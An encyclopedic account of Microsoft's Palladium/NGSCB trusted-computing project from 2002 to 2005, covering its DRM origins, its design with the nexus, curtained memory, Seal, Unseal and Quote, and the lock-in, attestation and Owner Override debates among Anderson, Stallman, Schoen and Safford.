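# Microsoft's Palladium and the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base, 2002–2005

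## What Microsoft announced, and where the project came from

Palladium was a Microsoft project to redesign PC hardware and Windows together, so that a program could keep its data hidden from everything else on the machine and prove its identity to outside parties. Such projects, known as trusted computing, add hardware to a computer to identify and protect its software. Microsoft revealed the plan in June 2002, renamed it the Next-Generation Secure Computing Base (NGSCB) in January 2003 and sent it back for redesign in 2004. The only part that shipped is the disk encryption feature now called BitLocker.

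### The Newsweek article

Microsoft gave the story to one magazine, Newsweek, whose writer Steven Levy interviewed the engineers and their managers. Levy (2002), in *The Big Secret*, passed on their list of likely uses:

- The computer would check who was at the other end of a transaction, and where incoming programs came from.
- It would encrypt, or "seal", data against thieves, and would reveal any tampering with a document.
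- Viruses could not damage the protected parts of the system, because unauthorised programs would not run there.
- Spam would stop short of the inbox unless the sender had credentials that the user accepted.
- Online services, nicknamed "My Man", would hold a person's details without being able to read them, and would release to a bank, say, only what that person had authorised.
- Senders would keep control of what they sent. They could write an e-mail that nobody could forward, or a Word document that recipients could open only for a week.

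The last of these is digital rights management (DRM), which enforces a publisher's or sender's rules on how people may use a file. Microsoft was offering Palladium to film studios and record labels for this purpose, though Bill Gates told Levy that e-mail and documents had turned out to be "far more interesting domains" than music.

Several senior people spoke on the record, including Gates, the Windows chief Jim Allchin and the product manager Mario Juarez. Will Poole, a vice president, said that Microsoft would have to ship 100 million of these machines before the system "really makes a difference". Software companies had little reason to write protected programs for computers that few people owned, and without many such programs, buyers had little reason to pay extra for the computers. Microsoft expected banks, hospitals and governments to buy first, then large companies, and then consumers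 once tens of millions of machines were in use. It also needed the chipmakers to change their chips, and Dell, HP and IBM to change their PCs. Paul England, one of the project's founders, expected the first version to ship with bugs.

Microsoft later withdrew part of the list. In a technical FAQ of July 2003, Microsoft (2003) said that the system would not stop spam or prevent viruses, and blamed "some hype in the media" for the idea that it would. Ordinary Windows, including any viruses, would still run beside the protected area, so users would still need antivirus software. The system could help that software check that it had not been corrupted. But Microsoft had contributed to the hype too. In an interview that Microsoft (2002) published on its press site on 1 July 2002, a week after the Newsweek article, John Manferdelli, the head of the Palladium unit, said that Palladium would "greatly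 reduce the risk of many viruses and spyware".

### From film copying to general security

The project began in 1997, when Peter Biddle, the Microsoft manager who dealt with the makers of DVD drives, started looking for ways to calm the film studios' fear of digital copying, according to Levy. He joined two Microsoft researchers, England and Manferdelli, and they set out to build virtual vaults inside Windows. The three had no official project and took the time from their regular jobs.

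In the Microsoft interview, Manferdelli dated the start to "about four years ago", which would be 1998, and described a small group working on the protection of online movies, whereas Gates remembered music. All three men agree that the team set out to protect entertainment and only later saw a wider use.

Technically, that step was small. A film player on a PC must hold the key that unlocks the film, and on an ordinary PC other software can search memory for the key. Manferdelli called this an inherent weakness of every DRM system that stores its keys in software. A vault that keeps the film key from a copying program would also keep a bank password from a virus. The team concluded that at least part of the vault had to be in hardware, which made the job far larger. They would have to add new functions to Windows without breaking existing programs, and then persuade the industry to change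 the basic design of the PC.

Intel rejected the idea at first but accepted it later. Its rival AMD had been considering similar ideas and joined readily. Microsoft's Windows organisation gradually came to support the project, and in October 2001 the company formally approved it and set up a product unit so that people could work on it full time.

Microsoft never hid this history, which later added to the suspicion that DRM was the real purpose. Manferdelli maintained that Palladium and DRM were separate technologies and that neither required the other. DRM sets the rules for a file, and Palladium would offer a stronger way to enforce them. This describes the software accurately, but it also implies that Palladium would make DRM harder to break.

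### Hashes, signatures and the security chip

The design uses two standard cryptographic tools. The first is the cryptographic hash, a short number calculated from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and it should be practically impossible to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify a program, because a matching hash shows that every bit of the program is as expected.

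A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically linked keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true or that the signer is honest.

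A signature made on a PC can be trusted only if other software cannot read the private key. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip fixed inside the computer, protects keys from other software and records which software has started. Microsoft usually called it the Security Support Component in its 2003 documents. According to the Microsoft FAQ, the chip contains at least one private key for signing and one secret key for encrypting stored data, and neither ever leaves it. Programs send data to the chip, which encrypts, decrypts, signs or hashes it. Someone with physical access to the machine might still extract the keys, but this would expose only that computer.

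The TPM chip came from the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), an industry group that Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 1999. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) replaced it in April 2003 and adopted its specifications. Palladium and the TCPA appeared in the news at about the same time, and outsiders easily mistook them for a single project. They overlapped only in the TPM, which the alliance specified and Palladium used. Palladium also required changes to the processor, the memory controller, the graphics hardware, the keyboard and the mouse, as well as a new piece of Windows.

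In mid-2003, Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor were selling version 1.1 TPMs, and IBM was already shipping PCs with security features based on that version. Microsoft stated in the FAQ that systems built with these chips would not support NGSCB. It was working within the TCG on version 1.2, which it expected to meet its needs.

### Why trust in Microsoft was low

Levy named "getting people to trust Microsoft" as one of the hurdles. This was especially hard in 2002 because a federal appeals court had upheld the finding a year earlier that Microsoft had illegally maintained its monopoly in PC operating systems. CIOL noted that the company was still wrapping up that case when it turned to promoting Palladium. Palladium would at first work only with Windows, and Levy pointed out that this would strengthen the same monopoly in the short run.

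Windows also had a poor security record. In November 2001 Allchin told an interviewer that Windows XP no longer contained any buffer overflows, a common programming error that can let an attacker take over a machine. Within weeks researchers found one in a networking feature that few people needed but XP switched on by default. In January 2002 Gates sent the company's 50,000 employees a memo on "Trustworthy Computing", telling every division to put security, privacy and availability first. The Newsweek article appeared five months later, too soon for anyone to know whether the memo had changed anything.

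Microsoft responded by briefing security experts, government agencies and civil-liberties groups, and by promising to publish the source code of the most sensitive component. Webster (2002), in *CNET News*, quoted Juarez on the reason: "people will need to trust this". The component was some thousands of lines long, short enough that outside experts could realistically read all of it. A year later, in the July 2003 FAQ, Microsoft was still promising to publish the code. Some of those it briefed were ready to wait and see. The internet expert Dave Farber told Levy that the benefits probably outweighed the risks, and that he would "squeal like a bloody pig" if Microsoft got it wrong.

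### A new name, a demonstration and the first code

Microsoft dropped the name Palladium on Friday 24 January 2003. A CNET report from that day, preserved in Neowin's *What's in a name?*, gives the company's reasons. Juarez said Microsoft had long intended to change the name. The company also faced a possible legal fight with a small firm over the word. Juarez added that the attention and "misunderstanding" around the old name had been a factor, but denied that Microsoft was dodging criticism.

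Few commentators accepted this. Princeton CITP's *Microsoft De-Names Palladium* gave the official reason as a trademark held by another company, together with Microsoft's wish not to look like a bully, but said the likelier reason was that the name had picked up too many bad associations, many of them undeserved. Techdirt's *Palladium Has No Name Anymore* suggested more bluntly that people are less likely to criticise a name they forget. Sulzberger's *FYI* (2003), posted to a cryptography mailing list, called the new name an "Orwellian grab" of a generic phrase and urged others to keep saying Palladium. Juarez had himself conceded that the old name's reputation played a part, so the two sides disagreed about how large that part was.

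Microsoft next set out to show a working system at its Windows Hardware Engineering Conference (WinHEC), held in New Orleans in May 2003. It chose the conference because the people who attend design the machines. That spring, Microsoft engineer Brandon Baker told IT World Canada that the company planned to use "real hardware as opposed to emulators". Gates introduced the system in his keynote on 6 May, and the company scheduled 16 hours of technical sessions on it. Microsoft's *Bill Gates Unveils Next Wave of Windows PC Innovation at WinHEC 2003* (2003) described the demonstration by Mike Nash, the vice president for security, as the first in public. Nash and his colleagues showed a finance program and a live chat tool, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft przedstawia technologię Next-Generation Secure Computing Base* (2003).

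The hardware fell short of Baker's plan. Kanellos (2003), in *Microsoft*, described the prototype as based on "real and emulated hardware". It used emulators, which are software that imitates a chip, because few of the real parts existed yet. An emulator can show how a protected program would look and behave, but not how well the finished machine would resist an attack, because the barrier meant to stop the attacker is itself only software.

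The team had nonetheless made real progress. In an interview that Microsoft (2003) published during the conference, Biddle said that over the past year the team had got the nexus running for the first time. The nexus was a small, separate operating system kernel designed to run beside Windows and host the protected programs. The team had also put a protected window on the screen and, with help from the hardware, divided memory so that one protected program could not access another's memory. Biddle expected customers to test a beta version in 2004.

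The release plan, which mattered to chipmakers deciding whether to spend money on new parts, was less settled. Bekker (2003), in *Palladium on Display at WinHEC*, reported on the day of the keynote that NGSCB would be part of Longhorn, the next Windows, which Microsoft now planned for 2005. He thought the news fairly reliable because hardware makers base their designs on what they hear at WinHEC. Two days later, Biddle told Kanellos that NGSCB would be released as separate software and that pieces of it would move into Longhorn over time. By July, Microsoft was again stating in its FAQ that Longhorn would include NGSCB.

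In *Secure PC Effort Continues* (2 June 2003), outside analysts at Directions on Microsoft predicted that NGSCB would probably miss Longhorn's release because of open technical and political questions. They also warned that hardware makers might refuse to build the new chip sets, processors and peripherals if customers did not clearly want the system. This was the supplier's side of Poole's 100 million problem. The same month, Microsoft took the demonstration to its campus in Mountain View, California, and to New York to win over more people.

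Microsoft first gave code to outside developers in October 2003, at its Professional Developers Conference in Los Angeles. The code was a preview that let programmers try writing software that used the new protections. Microsoft also narrowed its aims at the conference. IT World Canada reported that the first version would serve only specific business applications, not consumer software. Microsoft had always planned to serve businesses first, but private users, for whom much of the Newsweek list had been written, would now have to wait for a later version, and Microsoft gave no date for it.

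## How the design worked, and Microsoft's case for it

Five Microsoft engineers, including England and Lampson, set out the design in *A Trusted Open Platform*, published in the July 2003 issue of IEEE Computer. The paper starts from a weakness in ordinary PCs. The Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces rules about who may open which file. But Windows and the device drivers that many companies write for it run to tens of millions of lines of constantly changing code. One programming error or deliberate back door in that code can let an attacker bypass all the rules. A game with a back door can then read a confidential company document, and a bank cannot tell whether a payment order came from its customer or from a program under an attacker's control.

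Game consoles, set-top boxes and smart cards avoid much of this because they do not run unknown software. They are safer than PCs but far less flexible, and the engineers did not expect them to replace the PC. In Microsoft's design, any software could run, but the machine would identify each program before giving it access to protected data. The engineers called this authenticated operation. For instance, a user could give two named programs access to the household accounts and deny it to all other software on the PC, including Windows.

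The engineers also worked under commercial limits. People had to be able to add software and devices without a central authority's approval, most existing peripherals had to keep working, and the changes could not make PCs much more expensive to build. The engineers saw little hope in adding the new protections to Windows, because it was too large to trust. Instead, they left Windows almost unchanged and put a much smaller operating system beside it.

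### Two systems on one machine

A layer of software called the machine monitor divides the computer in two. Windows, its drivers and all existing programs run on what Microsoft called the left-hand side. The nexus runs on the right-hand side with its protected programs, called Nexus Computing Agents, or agents. An agent can be a whole application or only the sensitive part of one, in which case the rest runs in Windows.

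The nexus can be small because it leaves most tasks to Windows. Barrett (2005), in the master's thesis *Towards an Open Trusted Computing Framework*, examined the preview version that Microsoft gave to developers in late 2003, in which the nexus relied on Windows for file and network access. Data would leave the right-hand side only in encrypted form, so Windows would store files that it could not read. Windows, or a virus in it, could still delete those files, so the design protects secrecy and exposes tampering but does not prevent data loss.

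While an agent is running, its data sits in curtained memory, which the hardware prevents Windows from reaching. Barrett describes two changes behind this: the processor gains a new mode, and each page of memory gains a marker bit in the table that the processor uses to find it. The processor can reach a marked page only in the new mode, so even the Windows kernel is shut out. The nexus side can still read Windows' memory. Only the nexus separates agents from one another. It does this in software, much as Windows separates ordinary programs, so an agent's safety depends on the nexus being sound.

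The nexus starts from within a running copy of Windows that may already have a virus, so the hardware does the checking. It calculates the hash of the nexus code during loading, records the hash in the TPM (the engineers' "security coprocessor") and starts the code in a fixed state. A virus can load a doctored nexus, but that version has a different hash and gets none of the genuine one's secrets. Because the nexus starts late, nobody has to trust the BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC, or the other start-up code that comes from many suppliers. Microsoft also argued in its FAQ that the nexus cannot stop Windows, Linux or any ordinary program from running, because it plays no part in starting the machine.

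The last part of the design protects what the user types and sees. The keyboard encrypts each keystroke, and only the nexus can decrypt it, so a keylogger in Windows records nothing useful. The nexus then passes the keystroke to the right agent or back to Windows. Agents send their windows to the graphics hardware over a protected path. Brooks (2003) noted in *NGSCB Spells Better Security for Windows* that protecting input and output would require changes to graphics adapters and to input devices or the USB hubs they plug into. Microsoft had not yet worked out how to support wireless keyboards or accessibility software. According to Barrett, the company did not at first intend these paths for playing protected films, because encryption slows a device too much for video.

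### Seal, Unseal and Quote

All of this depends on identifying programs reliably. A program's code ID is the cryptographic hash of its code, but for some programs, hashing the code alone is not enough. A script interpreter's behavior depends on the script it runs, so the engineers proposed hashing the interpreter and the script together.

A program never reports its own code ID. The layer beneath it measures the program and supplies the result: the hardware does this for the nexus, and the nexus does it for agents. Each layer can offer three operations to the layer above. England and Peinado (2008), in *Saving and Retrieving Data Based on Symmetric Key Encryption*, a Microsoft patent that goes back to filings of 2002 and 2003, gives sealing in pseudo-code. In simplified form, the operations are:

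- Seal(S, R) protects a secret S so that only the program with code ID R can read it. The layer below adds the caller's own code ID, C, to make the record b = (S, R, C). It returns two items: the encrypted record, Encrypt(K2, b), and a message authentication code, MAC(K1, b), which is a checksum that nobody can calculate without the key. K1 and K2 come from a single secret key that the layer keeps to itself.
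- Unseal takes those two items, decrypts the record and recalculates the checksum. If the checksum does not match, someone has altered the data or it came from another machine, and Unseal fails. If it matches, Unseal compares the code ID of the program now calling with R. Only if they are the same does it return S, together with the sealer's ID, C.
- Quote(m) joins the caller's message m to the caller's code ID, signs the result with the platform's private key and returns it. The caller can send this to an outside party, along with certificates for the key.

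Unseal returns the sealer's ID because any program can seal data for any other. An attacker's program could therefore seal a key of the attacker's choosing for an agent. If the agent mistook that key for its own encryption key, it would encrypt everything with a key the attacker knew. The agent can prevent this by checking the sealer's ID before using the key.

An attacker could record a Quote from a healthy machine, change the software and send the old Quote again, because a signature remains valid for as long as the key does. To prevent this, the outside party first sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The agent includes the nonce in the message to be signed, so an old Quote will contain the wrong number.

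Abadi and Wobber, in *A Logical Account of NGSCB* (2004), worked out what the outside party can conclude from a Quote. They used a formal logic in which "P says s" means that P makes or supports the statement s, and P | C means P quoting C. When agent A runs on nexus N, and the TPM signs with key K, a Quote of the statement s becomes:

K | N | A says s

The recipient now knows one key and two hashes, which mean nothing by themselves. It also needs a certificate for K from the chip's manufacturer, one for N from the nexus's author and one for A from the agent's author, as well as a reason to trust all three signers. It can then conclude that s came from an approved agent running on an approved nexus and an approved chip. Much of attestation therefore depends on a system of certificates outside the PC, which somebody would have to build and run. Bryan Willman, one of the five engineers, compared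 attestation to a notary, who confirms who signed a document without judging its contents.

### A banking agent, step by step

Suppose a bank distributes an agent with the code ID 4F2A. (Real code IDs are much longer.) The agent creates a key for authorising payments and calls Seal, specifying that only 4F2A can read the key. Windows stores the sealed key on the ordinary hard disk.

A virus then gets into Windows. It can copy the sealed key to another computer, but that computer's TPM holds different keys, so Unseal fails there. It cannot read the key from the running agent either, because of the curtained memory. So the virus alters the agent's file on the disk to make the agent leak the key the next time it starts. When the nexus loads the altered file, it calculates the file's code ID as 9C01. The altered agent calls Unseal, which compares 9C01 with 4F2A and returns an error. The customer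 can no longer make payments from this PC, but the key is safe.

After the customer reinstalls the genuine agent and logs in, the bank sends the nonce 8316. The agent calls Quote on a message containing 8316 and a new key for this session. The bank checks the certificates and the signature, confirms that the nonce is 8316 and finds 4F2A on its list of approved agents. Because the Quote also covers the session key, the bank knows that later messages under that key come from the same agent. The altered version could also have obtained a Quote with a valid signature, but that Quote would have contained 9C01, and the bank would have refused it.

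Some months later the bank fixes a bug and releases a new version, whose code ID is B3D8. Unseal treats B3D8 as a different program, just as it did 9C01, so the new version cannot open the payment key. Before the old version is replaced, it must unseal the key and seal it again with B3D8 as the program allowed to open it.

The old version must first make sure that B3D8 is the update. England and colleagues suggested building the publisher's public key into each version. The update arrives with a signed statement naming the new code ID, and the old version checks the signature before resealing anything. The nexus can handle its own updates in the same way, or an administrator can type in the new code ID by hand. The scheme adds steps to every update. The bank has to add B3D8 to its list, and remove 4F2A if the bug was serious. Anyone who stole the bank's signing key could also direct customers'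 secrets to a program of their own.

Replacing the computer causes a similar problem, because sealed data is tied to one TPM. The engineers left this to software as well, with the nexus and agents setting their own rules for backing up data or moving it to a new machine.

### Privacy measures

Sealing and quoting both require keys that are unique to each machine. If two machines shared a sealing key, each could open the other's data, and if they shared a signing key, each could pass for the other. But websites could use a unique key to track a machine across the web. The engineers treated this as a risk of their design and proposed several safeguards.

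The user would have to switch the system on, and could use sealed storage without attestation. Seal would add random data each time, so that sealing the same file twice gave different results and revealed nothing about the machine. Software would need the user's permission to see the platform's public key. Microsoft added in the FAQ that any chip function that might identify the machine would work only once per reset, and that resetting the chip required switching the PC off and on by hand.

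For everyday use, Microsoft wanted outside companies to act as identity providers. The nexus would create a random key pair, sign the public key with the chip's permanent key, and send it to a provider with the manufacturer's certificate for the chip. The provider would check the signature and the certificate, then issue a new certificate stating that the random key belonged to a genuine NGSCB machine, without identifying which one. A user could collect any number of these pseudonyms and show a different one to each website.

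This moves the problem to the provider, which sees both the permanent key and the pseudonym. Microsoft acknowledged in the FAQ that providers would be technically able to keep a record linking the two. The user would have to trust the provider not to misuse such a record or let it leak. Microsoft also encouraged an approach that needs less trust, in which the chip proves that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Abadi and Wobber described one form of this, group signatures, where nobody can tell which chip in a large group produced a given signature.

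### What Microsoft wanted it for

Microsoft presented the system as a general tool for anyone with something to protect. It said companies could use it to protect drug formulas, medical data, legal records and business plans, and for individuals it stressed online banking, shopping and medical privacy.

Abadi and Wobber described a banking example, which they credit to Butler Lampson and Paul Leach. The customer banks in an ordinary browser, which may be infected. To confirm a transfer, the bank sends an image of the order to a small agent, which displays it over the protected path, perhaps in a window with a special border. The customer reads it, types a password and clicks OK. The agent then reports to the bank that someone with the customer's password approved that exact image. A virus in the browser cannot change the amount on the screen or click OK. The example is strong because only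 a small piece of software has to become an agent, and because the bank and the customer want the same thing.

Willman gave weaker examples in an interview that Microsoft published during the May 2003 conference. In one, a drug company keeps its test results in NGSCB, which "ensures that those files can't be breached or modified in any way". Willman claimed less in the paper he co-wrote with other engineers. In another example, a shopper sends a postal address to a store whose software prints a label and then deletes the address. If the store also had NGSCB machines, attestation could show that it was running that software, but could not stop an employee from copying the address off the label.

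Microsoft also had to answer the fear that it would control what people ran on their own PCs. It said in the FAQ that anyone could write an agent without its approval, and that no agent could block or delete other software without the user's permission. Anyone could also write a rival nexus, although Microsoft held patents on much of the design and had not announced licence terms. On DRM, it argued that the same protection that enforced a film studio's rules on a customer's PC could enforce a patient's rules on a hospital's PC.

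Microsoft's Biddle told Bekker (2003), in *Palladium*, that he expected only a single-digit percentage of new PCs to support NGSCB in the first year, with the tipping point coming in the second or third. Existing programs would gain nothing until their makers rewrote them or added agents.

### Attacks the design would not stop

In principle, no software attack should get past the protections on a correctly configured machine, but England and colleagues acknowledged that in practice this depends on hardware and software without security bugs. Keeping Windows, the BIOS and most drivers out of the trusted code makes the problem smaller, but the nexus and each agent can still have bugs. Code IDs do not help if an attacker takes over a running agent by sending it malformed data, because the ID recorded when the agent started stays the same, and Unseal and Quote go on working.

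The design also did not require any defence against physical tampering, because such protection costs money and most attacks on users came through software. The engineers therefore expected that attackers would compromise some machines this way. An attacker who did so would have everything sealed on that machine, along with its signing key, and could pass off any software as genuine. Others could revoke the key if the attacker published it, but otherwise a company might discover the tampering only by inspecting its hardware.

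How much physical attacks matter depends on who the attacker is. A remote attacker cannot open a PC's case, but its owner can. Barrett points out that trusted computing treats the owner as a possible attacker, so even someone with full administrator rights should not be able to extract an agent's secrets using software. He quotes David Safford of IBM as saying that an owner with physical access could "easily" recover the secrets in a TPM, but Barrett doubts it would be easy, because it requires reading signals from the motherboard.

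This gap matters little for a bank customer, who has no reason to attack the machine, or for a company that controls its own offices. But a film distributor sends its files to the machines of millions of people who may want to copy them. England and colleagues wrote that such a distributor must assume that some customers have machines with broken security and can get around the copy protection and pass the film on. The commercial damage would depend partly on how efficiently copies spread, which Biddle and others examined in a separate paper on the "darknet" of file sharing.

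## The critics' case and the replies

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, published a list of questions and answers about trusted computing in mid-2002, and it soon appeared in a dozen other languages. Anderson (2003) argued in the August revision, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, that the technology would move ultimate control of a PC from its owner to whoever wrote the software running on it.

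### Anderson on lock-in and censorship

Anderson's main argument was economic. He cited economists who valued a software company at roughly what it would cost all its customers to switch to a competitor. If switching would cost a customer $50,000, the supplier can charge that customer almost $50,000 more than a rival would, over the years, before switching saves the customer money. A company that already dominates a mature market, as Microsoft did with Office, can therefore grow faster than the market only by making it harder for customers to leave.

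Anderson gave the example of a law firm that wants to switch from Office to the free OpenOffice. In 2003 the firm had to install the software, train its staff and convert its files. Five years later it might hold protected documents from a thousand clients, and it would need a signed digital certificate from each client before it could move their files to the new program. Anderson expected the firm to give up, which would allow Microsoft to raise its prices.

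Until then, software companies had got round such barriers by working out each other's file formats, as the makers of Word and WordPerfect did. European law protected their right to do this, but Anderson pointed out that it was only a right to try, and that a competitor would fail if the keys were locked in hardware.

He feared censorship for the same reason: a protected file would stay under its creator's control on other people's machines. He expected media players to download blacklists of pirated songs and refuse to play them. Once such lists existed, the police might get a court order to add child pornography, and then someone suing for libel might get one to add an offending document. Eventually a dictator's secret police could delete everything a dissident had ever written on her computer.

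Anderson accepted that users could switch the system off. But they would then lose the keys to their protected files and bank accounts, and he warned that by 2008 the consequences of switching it off might be "simply intolerable". He compared this to Word, which many people used only because everyone sent them Word documents. His forecast depended on NGSCB shipping and popular programs requiring it, and neither happened.

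Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, shared these fears and called the technology "treacherous computing" in *Can You Trust Your Computer?* (2002). In one of his examples, an employee receives an e-mail ordering something illegal and forwards it to a reporter, whose computer will not open it. In a 2015 postscript, Stallman judged the TPM a "total failure" for DRM and therefore harmless. He reversed this judgment in 2022 because the newer TPM2 could support both attestation and DRM. His example of actual harm, however, came from phones, where some banking apps will not run on GrapheneOS, a modified version of Android, because Google's attestation service does not recognise it as official.

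### Schoen's narrower objection

Seth Schoen was staff technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online. He began his October 2003 paper, *Trusted Computing*, by correcting other critics. He wrote that the most common mistake was to think the new PCs would refuse to run unapproved software. The design protected programs from one another, so it did not need to block any. The hardware did not depend on Windows either, and IBM researchers had already released software for using a TPM with Linux.

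Schoen accepted three of the four main features as useful: curtained memory, the protected path to the keyboard and screen, and sealed storage, which could keep a private diary unreadable even if a worm e-mailed it to strangers.

He objected to the fourth feature, attestation, because the owner could not falsify it. In 2003 a website had no reliable way to tell which program a visitor was using. Some banks claimed to require Internet Explorer, but users could set other browsers to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. They had done this when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned other browsers away. With attestation, users could only let the site learn which browser they were using or refuse, and a refusal would look suspicious.

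The same applied to Samba, a free program that can replace a Windows file server. Its developers had studied how Windows machines communicate and written software that produced the same messages. If Windows required an attestation first, Microsoft could lock Samba out however well it imitated a Windows server.

Schoen's *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (2004) added that this could happen even if nobody intended to harm competitors. Before a service can accept a program's code ID, somebody has to check that the program is safe, which Schoen thought could cost millions of dollars for a new platform. Services would check the popular programs first and might never reach the rest. Samba's developers had been able to make their software compatible on their own, but under attestation they would have to wait for services to check it, and the services had little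 reason to spend the money.

### The owner as attacker

David Safford of IBM Research had already replied to the first version of Anderson's list in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He wrote for himself, not for IBM, and defended only the TPM, not Palladium. He warned that Microsoft could use its patents to keep Linux off the Palladium hardware.

Safford argued that the chip was meant to protect users' keys and files from outside attack. Its designers had not tried to make it withstand physical attack by the owner, which DRM would have required. Microsoft did not design NGSCB to withstand such attacks either.

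This answers the charge only for owners willing to open the computer's case. Schoen was concerned with software. A program gets a new code ID whether its owner changes it deliberately or a virus changes it secretly, and a remote service can reject it either way. Microsoft defined DRM in its 2003 FAQ as enforcing rules even if the machine's owner later tries to subvert them, and said developers could build such systems on NGSCB.

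In the same FAQ, Microsoft said that owners were in complete control of their machines. The two statements are compatible only if control means the power to refuse or to switch off. Schoen found this definition too narrow. He wrote that, by that standard, people control a computer if they can turn it on and off, and a driver has full control of a car that resists every modification.

Treating the owner as an attacker can also be reasonable. Anderson credited Roger Needham, who had run Microsoft's research in Europe, with the example of a car's odometer. An owner selling the car should not be able to turn it back, and this restriction benefits the buyer.

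### Whether an optional feature is voluntary

Some developers of trusted computing answered Schoen that nobody had to give an attestation. He replied that people would have little choice if the services they needed required one. In its 2004 draft principles, the TCG condemned coercion but allowed it when appropriate, suggesting as an example that a bank that did not insist on attestation "might not stay solvent for long".

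Schoen found this odd, since banks were not insisting on it and remained solvent despite online fraud. He thought customers would willingly accept the protection if it served their interests. He also warned that the exception would spread, because any company could argue that it had to demand attestations if its competitors might gain by demanding them.

*EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), a pseudonymous post on the blog Unlimited Freedom, argued that Schoen had made the wrong comparison by assuming that the same services would exist without attestation. According to the post, some would be too risky to offer unless the provider could protect its data, and if the terms were as bad as the critics feared, a competitor could win customers by offering better ones. The post also argued that even lock-in was acceptable if buyers knew about it in advance, just as people on holiday accept that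 they can eat only at local restaurants.

This argument is strongest for new services. It is weaker when an existing bank or website starts to require attestations, because its customers then lose something. Competition also helps less with copyrighted works, as Schoen pointed out by quoting the writer Karen Coyle. Another newspaper's better terms don't help someone who wants to read the New York Times online.

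### DRM as the purpose or one use

In its FAQ, Microsoft repeated Manferdelli's answer that the system and DRM were separate, writing that "NGSCB is not DRM". It contrasted its design with proposals from some copyright owners to put monitoring systems in every machine. NGSCB could not filter content or search the internet for illegal copies.

Anderson called DRM the original motivation, and the project did begin with film protection. But DRM was no longer his main concern. He expected the entertainment industry to gain only "a bit", and thought the project would do more to strengthen companies like Microsoft and Intel against newcomers. He read Gates's remark that e-mail and documents were more interesting than music as a sign that Microsoft had understood the value of lock-in.

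Safford agreed with the critics about DRM itself, which he called "stupid" because it could never work and took away consumers' rights. But he thought condemning the chip because of DRM was like banning encryption because terrorists could use it. The comparison works well for sealed storage, which protects a diary and a film key equally, but less well for attestation. Schoen called attestation the "linchpin" of DRM, because without it a customer could download a film with a program that ignored the publisher's rules.

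Four Microsoft engineers who had worked on Palladium doubted that copy protection would succeed at all. LWN's *Microsoft examines the Darknet* reported that they presented their paper at a workshop on DRM. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), used "darknet" for all the ways in which people share copies, from file-sharing networks to discs passed between friends. They made three assumptions:

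- Some users will always obtain any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
- People will copy a work if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link these people to one another.

If all three assumptions hold, one machine with broken protection can supply copies to everyone. Lawsuits had shut down Napster, which depended on a central index, and might also defeat its successors. But students would still share files within their dormitories, families and groups of old schoolmates, and popular works would spread quickly from one group to the next. Stronger protection could reduce sales, because a song with restrictions is worth less to the buyer than the free copy. The engineers advised sellers to compete on convenience and price.

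The paper makes it hard to believe that these engineers expected Palladium to stop film piracy. It is weaker evidence of the company's aims, because a footnote states that the opinions are the engineers' own. The engineers also limited their argument to works sold to thousands or millions of people, and excluded military, industrial and personal secrets. The documents in Anderson's law-firm example would go to only a few recipients, so the paper gives no reason to think that protection would fail for them.

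### What the specification contained

Safford's strongest complaint was that critics presented speculation as fact. Anderson had written in the earlier version of his *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* that the chip took control when the PC started and checked the hardware and software against lists of approved and revoked items. He added that the chip would look for pirated copies of the operating system even when switched off. He concluded that the American government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs in a war by cancelling his Windows licences.

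Safford, who had tested a TPM under both Windows and Linux, replied that the chip only responded to requests and could not start or stop any program. The specification contained no approved list or list of revoked serial numbers. In the 2003 revision, Anderson described the chip as passive and dropped the claim that it looked for pirated software when off. But he now said the approved list was in the nexus, although Microsoft had said that anyone could write an agent without its approval.

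Microsoft also denied that NGSCB would help anyone find and delete unlicensed software, and said that it firmly opposed putting "policing functions" into PCs. It acknowledged, however, that a program could require a signed licence before running and enforce that requirement itself. Most of what Anderson feared in 2003 was enforcement of this kind, in which a media player or word processor would apply the blacklist and NGSCB would stop the owner from tampering with it. Schoen said that remote control was not part of NGSCB, but that NGSCB would make it very hard to defeat if a programmer added it.

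Safford was therefore right about the chip, but neither he nor Microsoft refuted Anderson's prediction of how software companies would use it. Anderson's precedent for lock-in was the ink cartridge. Since 1996, printer makers had put chips in cartridges so that their printers could reject other companies' ink. He argued that trusted computing would make the same tactic cheap for software companies.

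Anderson had less support for his fear of censorship. Such censorship would have required companies to build blacklists, most people to use programs that obeyed them, and courts to order additions. Biddle and colleagues thought that one version of the scheme, in which every player checks for hidden marks in copyrighted files, was "doomed to failure". In July 2002, Anderson had heard a Microsoft speaker say that such checks would work only if everyone used a trusted operating system, and that Linux users would have to be made to comply.

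### Owner Override

Schoen wanted to keep attestation but let the owner falsify it. An ordinary attestation is a signed copy of the hashes that the TPM keeps in a set of registers. Schoen, in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* (December 2003), proposed that the chip should also be able to sign values that the owner had chosen. Suppose a bank accepts only Internet Explorer, and a customer prefers another browser:

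1. The bank asks the customer's PC for an attestation.
2. The customer, who must be physically at the PC, identifies herself to the chip as its owner and requests an override.
3. She selects the values that the registers would hold if she were using Internet Explorer.
4. The chip signs those values in place of the real ones, and the bank lets her in.

A virus cannot do this, because it cannot be physically present. The bank would learn only whether the software had changed without the owner's knowledge, not whether it had changed at all. In an office, the company owns the PCs, so employees without its credentials could not override its rules.

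Schoen set out the gains and losses, which come to this:

| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with Owner Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank can detect a virus's changes to a customer's software | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company can enforce rules on its own PCs | Less effectively | Yes | Yes |
| Owners can use rival programs without a website knowing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Online games can shut out cheats' modified programs | No | Yes | No |
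| Projects can trust calculations done on strangers' PCs | No | Yes | No |
| Publishers can enforce DRM against owners | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |

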